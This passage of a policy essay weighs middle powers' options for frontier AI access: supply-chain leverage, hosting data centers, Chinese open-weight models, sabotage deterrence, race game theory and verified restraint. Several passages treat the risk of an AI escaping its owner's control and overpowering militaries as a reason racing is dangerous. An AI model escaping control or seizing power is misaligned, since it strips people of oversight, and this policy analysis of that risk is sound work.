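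Some middle powers make things that every frontier developer needs. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, and South Korea leads in the memory chips that AI processors need. Leicht would use this position as a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the joint project, the coalition would restrict the supplies needed to make chips for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf.

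Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. The dependence is also mutual. American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so the Netherlands does not fully control its strongest source of leverage. An embargo would also be slow to take effect, because the machines ASML has already delivered would keep making chips for a time. Once a country has used the threat, its customers have a strong reason to find another supplier. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls export controls on ASML a "desperation move".

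The machines are more useful as a threat held in reserve. The threat could persuade Washington to tolerate chip exports it only mildly disliked, but probably not to give up a decisive strategic advantage that was a year away.

Few countries have anything comparable. Chatham House recommends that middle powers with existing industrial strengths specialize, and such strengths take a long time to build. Taiwan, for example, began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

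More countries could host data centers. American developers are short of computing power, so a country could offer land, electricity and quick permits in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Leicht thinks a good offer would be a gigawatt of capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, within one to two years. Speed would make the offer valuable to developers. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life.

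Leicht would rather states make these deals with companies than with the American government. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble in December 2025, when American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. A company that had promised a host country the same models its American customers get would have its own reason to oppose restrictions that forced it to break the contract.

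Such a clause would have done nothing on June 12, 2026, because American customers lost Fable 5 too. It would have been more relevant two weeks later, when Washington restored Mythos 5 to American organizations only. But Leicht thinks hosting helps less with models like Mythos 5, where access depends mostly on whether American officials trust the recipient's security. Washington would also be least willing to store the best models on foreign soil.

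Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that integrating with American laboratories would deepen Europe's capture. Her warning applies most strongly to countries that rebuild their industries around a model they cannot replace. Hosting a data center is a smaller commitment, and the host could rent it to someone else. But the data center protects the host only while computing power is scarce, and a monopolist with automated construction might soon have plenty of it at home.

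### Turning to China

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, Davidson considers siding with China the only sensible alternative to dependence on the United States. He asks why middle powers should keep sending chips to the United States or supporting it militarily if Washington refused to share frontier AI and Beijing offered it. He wants them to be willing to switch, and hopes this willingness will make switching unnecessary.

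The threat to switch to a Chinese model works only if China has one worth switching to. Brazil or Indonesia could make the threat more believably than Japan, which relies on American protection largely because of China and could end up less safe by switching. A country that did switch would depend on Beijing instead of Washington, and would be no safer if China then became the monopolist. Having two suppliers protects a country because each would lose a customer by behaving badly. An AI monopoly would remove that protection.

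Washington has an interest in making states choose between its AI partnerships and others. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, which also signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling recipients that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power project unconnected to China.

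### Open-weight models and fast followers

A country that downloads the weights of a Chinese model can use it without relying on the Chinese government's goodwill, because neither the government nor the developer can switch off the downloaded copy. Lawfare reported that the day after Washington cut off Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as access without borders.

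The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The Chinese models are therefore already a fair substitute for many businesses, but a weaker one for a security agency. They also need chips. Japan's new Noetra project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, less than 1 percent of the number in Leicht's estimate, and even these leave it exposed to American export rules. Brookings suggests that middle powers stockpile such chips together. Stockpiling chips and downloaded models is probably the cheapest insurance available.

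Open-weight models protect a country from losing access to AI but not from falling behind, and their Chinese developers could stop publishing them. Middle powers could therefore fund a "fast follower" of their own, a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht thinks this is a mistake. If Washington restricts access to the best models, followers can no longer study them or train on their outputs, so the gap widens. If Washington keeps access open, importing American models is cheaper than funding a follower.

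His dilemma leaves out what happened in June, when access disappeared for 18 days and then came back. A follower four months behind would have been a good substitute during those weeks. But it would not protect a country whose opponent could do decisive harm in four months, which is the danger the self-help argument is about.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might also rely on its ability to sabotage a rival's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would use espionage and cyberattacks against the project and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The three writers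 think the superpowers are already close to this position because data centers are hard to defend, and they advise governments to build them far from cities.

Sabotage fits the logic of self-help well because it requires only the ability to do damage. A state can use it without a charter, a promise or a frontier model, which directly contradicts the claim that a state must have frontier AI of its own.

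However, a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know when to act. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage would have to come during research, when nobody can say which training run will be decisive. If the state acts too early, it starts a crisis over nothing, and if it waits too long, it may no longer be able to hurt its rival. Copies of the model's weights could survive the loss of a data center, and damaged projects can start again, so the state might have to strike every few years. Bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centers would also risk war.

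A middle power's threat to sabotage American data centers is hard to believe, since a country like Canada would not bomb Virginia. Davidson suggests that allies be able, with American consent, to destroy American data centers if they lose access to frontier AI. That would give weaker states real leverage, but each additional state able to strike might do so by mistake or over an unrelated quarrel. Suppose each state had an independent 2 percent chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk of an unjustified strike would be about 4 percent with two such states and 33 percent with twenty. Few investors would build a data center at that risk, so giving many states this power would come close to banning frontier AI, with the most nervous state enforcing the ban.

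### When each option works

In the Carnegie essay on middle powers, Winter-Levy and his coauthors argue that the right strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives, a gap they call the "frontier premium". In the scenario they call "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large, they advise some countries to find a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Their two variables suggest roughly the following about the options above.

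| Progress | Gap | What would help a middle power most | What would help least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Supply-chain leverage, or threats of sabotage, used early | Open-weight models |
| Slow | Large | A joint frontier model; hosting in return for access | Open-weight models |
| Fast | Small | Open-weight models, with enough chips to run each new one | A joint frontier model, which others would soon match |
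| Slow | Small | Open-weight models; choosing between American and Chinese suppliers | A joint frontier model or sabotage, which would cost more than the danger justifies |

A state's need for its own frontier AI is most urgent when progress is fast and the gap is large, because without it the state might be defenseless. But that is also when a latecomer is least likely to catch up. Leicht thinks the joint project might deploy a frontier model two years after its launch if things went well, which could be too late. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that states already in the race face the same problem, because the leader's advantage can only grow once the best AI also makes the fastest improvements to AI.

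When the gap is small, a middle power needs a frontier system much less. A middle power that strictly followed self-help would therefore pursue frontier AI when the attempt was either likely to fail or hardly necessary. The exception is when progress is slow and the gap is large, because states working together would then have time to catch up and a good reason to try.

Governments have to choose before they know which of these worlds they are in. Winter-Levy and his coauthors recommend chokepoints because they are useful in almost every case and most useful in the dangerous ones. A charter would make a large gap more likely, because it would forbid everyone but the monopolist from doing frontier work. A state that signed it would therefore be making open-weight models a worse fallback for itself.

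### Whether self-help defeats itself

The United States and China can each build frontier AI, but problems arise if both do. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing itself threatens the racer's survival.

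The first danger is war, since a rival that expects to lose has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The racer avoids this only if the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, can't see the project or still thinks it can win. Ignorance of the stakes would contradict the assumption that states are well informed. A project of that size is unlikely to stay hidden, and if the rival still thinks it can win, the race is close and the racer may lose it.

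The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system able to defeat every foreign military could presumably defeat its owner's as well. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which is when keeping control would be hardest. Competition also leaves less time for safety work. The third danger, described in the paper's argument about checks and balances, is that the people who control the system could escape domestic checks on their power.

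More projects could mean more chances of an accident. If each had a 10 percent chance of ending in an AI that nobody controls, five independent projects would have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one such AI. Even with good intentions, Leicht's coalition would add another competitor to the race.

A realist can accept all of this and still advise a state to build. If China goes ahead, the United States gains little by holding back, because it still faces danger from a Chinese system, whether controlled or uncontrolled. Both governments may understand that racing is bad for both, but knowing this doesn't let either hold the other to a promise. Waltz made a similar point in 1959 with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. One sees a hare and leaves, because he can't be sure that the others won't.

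Katzke and Futerman reply that the hunters face a trust dilemma. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, they don't want to cheat. Each prefers the stag and leaves only for fear that another hunter will. An example shows how much trust this requires. Suppose the present balance of power is worth 1 to each of two rivals and winning the race is worth 1.5, but any winner has a 40 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which leaves both with nothing. A state that races alone and wins can then expect 0.9. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.45. A state that holds back while the other races gets nothing.

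| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 1 | 0 |
| The state builds | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Each state does best if both hold back, but a state should hold back only if it is at least 82 percent sure that its rival will. The realists are right that a shared danger does not remove the need for trust.

The outcome also depends on how dangerous the two governments think the technology is. If they put the risk of losing control at 20 percent instead of 40, racing alone is worth 1.2, and each would cheat even if it were certain that the other would not. In this example, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma whenever the perceived risk is below one in three.

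### Verified restraint as an alternative to monopoly

The great powers could agree that nobody will develop AI beyond a set level, and let inspectors check. The leading states would keep their existing systems, but no one would have a stronger one. No higher authority would enforce this agreement either, so the first step of the self-help argument applies to it as much as to a charter. But the agreement differs from a charter in what a state can do when the other side cheats.

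Suppose, in the example, that inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching a secret project early enough for the other state to restart its own and race on equal terms. This reduces both the gain from cheating and the harm from being cheated, so the trust each state needs falls from 82 percent to 16 percent. If both states put the risk of losing control at only 20 percent, no amount of trust is enough without inspections, but 30 percent is enough with them.

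Inspections would help a state much less if it had closed its program under a monopolist's charter. Even with perfect warning, it would have nothing comparable to restart, and its opponent would already be years ahead. Under mutual restraint, each great power retains its chips, engineers and models at the agreed level, so its survival depends on its own ability to respond rather than on a promise. The Acheson-Lilienthal report sought a similar strategic balance in 1946, but under its plan an international authority would have run the dangerous plants.

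A middle power would have no frontier program to restart in either case. But under mutual restraint, at least two strong states would have their own reasons to stop any cheating. Smaller countries have long relied on great powers to check each other in this way. Cheap models would also have time to catch up with the agreed level, which would shrink the gap that makes middle powers vulnerable. They would not need a $500 billion project or a superintelligence that refuses to crush them.

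The main weakness of such an agreement is that inspectors might not catch cheating in time. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, and that verification has worked in the past under these conditions. The first claim looks doubtful, since companies now build frontier models to sell them, on the same kinds of chips that serve ordinary customers. Size is a better reason for optimism. The project Leicht describes would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce, and would be hard to hide. But better methods let developers do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power would have to become stricter over time. Research into such methods is much harder to detect than a data center. After a decade of it, a state that broke the agreement might reach superintelligence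 within weeks, too quickly for anyone to restart a rival program.

Governments could add a penalty by controlling the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would deny advanced chips to any state without a certified system of regulation, on the model of the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. But it would leave frontier training to a project run by the United States and its allies. China would still face a monopoly, though one with better inspections, so the self-help argument would apply in full. A threat of sabotage would be more even-handed. It would also be less likely to be triggered by mistake than under *Superintelligence Strategy* alone, because the states would have agreed in advance what counted as a breach.

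Mutual restraint also has drawbacks that a monopoly avoids. Everyone would give up, or at least postpone, the medicines and wealth that stronger AI might bring, while a monopolist could keep developing it slowly. The parties would also have to agree on how capable AI systems may be. If they set the limit at the level of the best American system, the United States keeps its lead and China can make the same complaint Gromyko did. If they set it lower, the United States has to give up systems it already uses.

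In November 2026 Chinese officials were pushing back against calls for a slowdown. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) finds that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, are skeptical of a slowdown but do not reject it. This falls far short of the confidence the example requires without inspections, but it may be enough to begin talks about what inspectors would be allowed to see.
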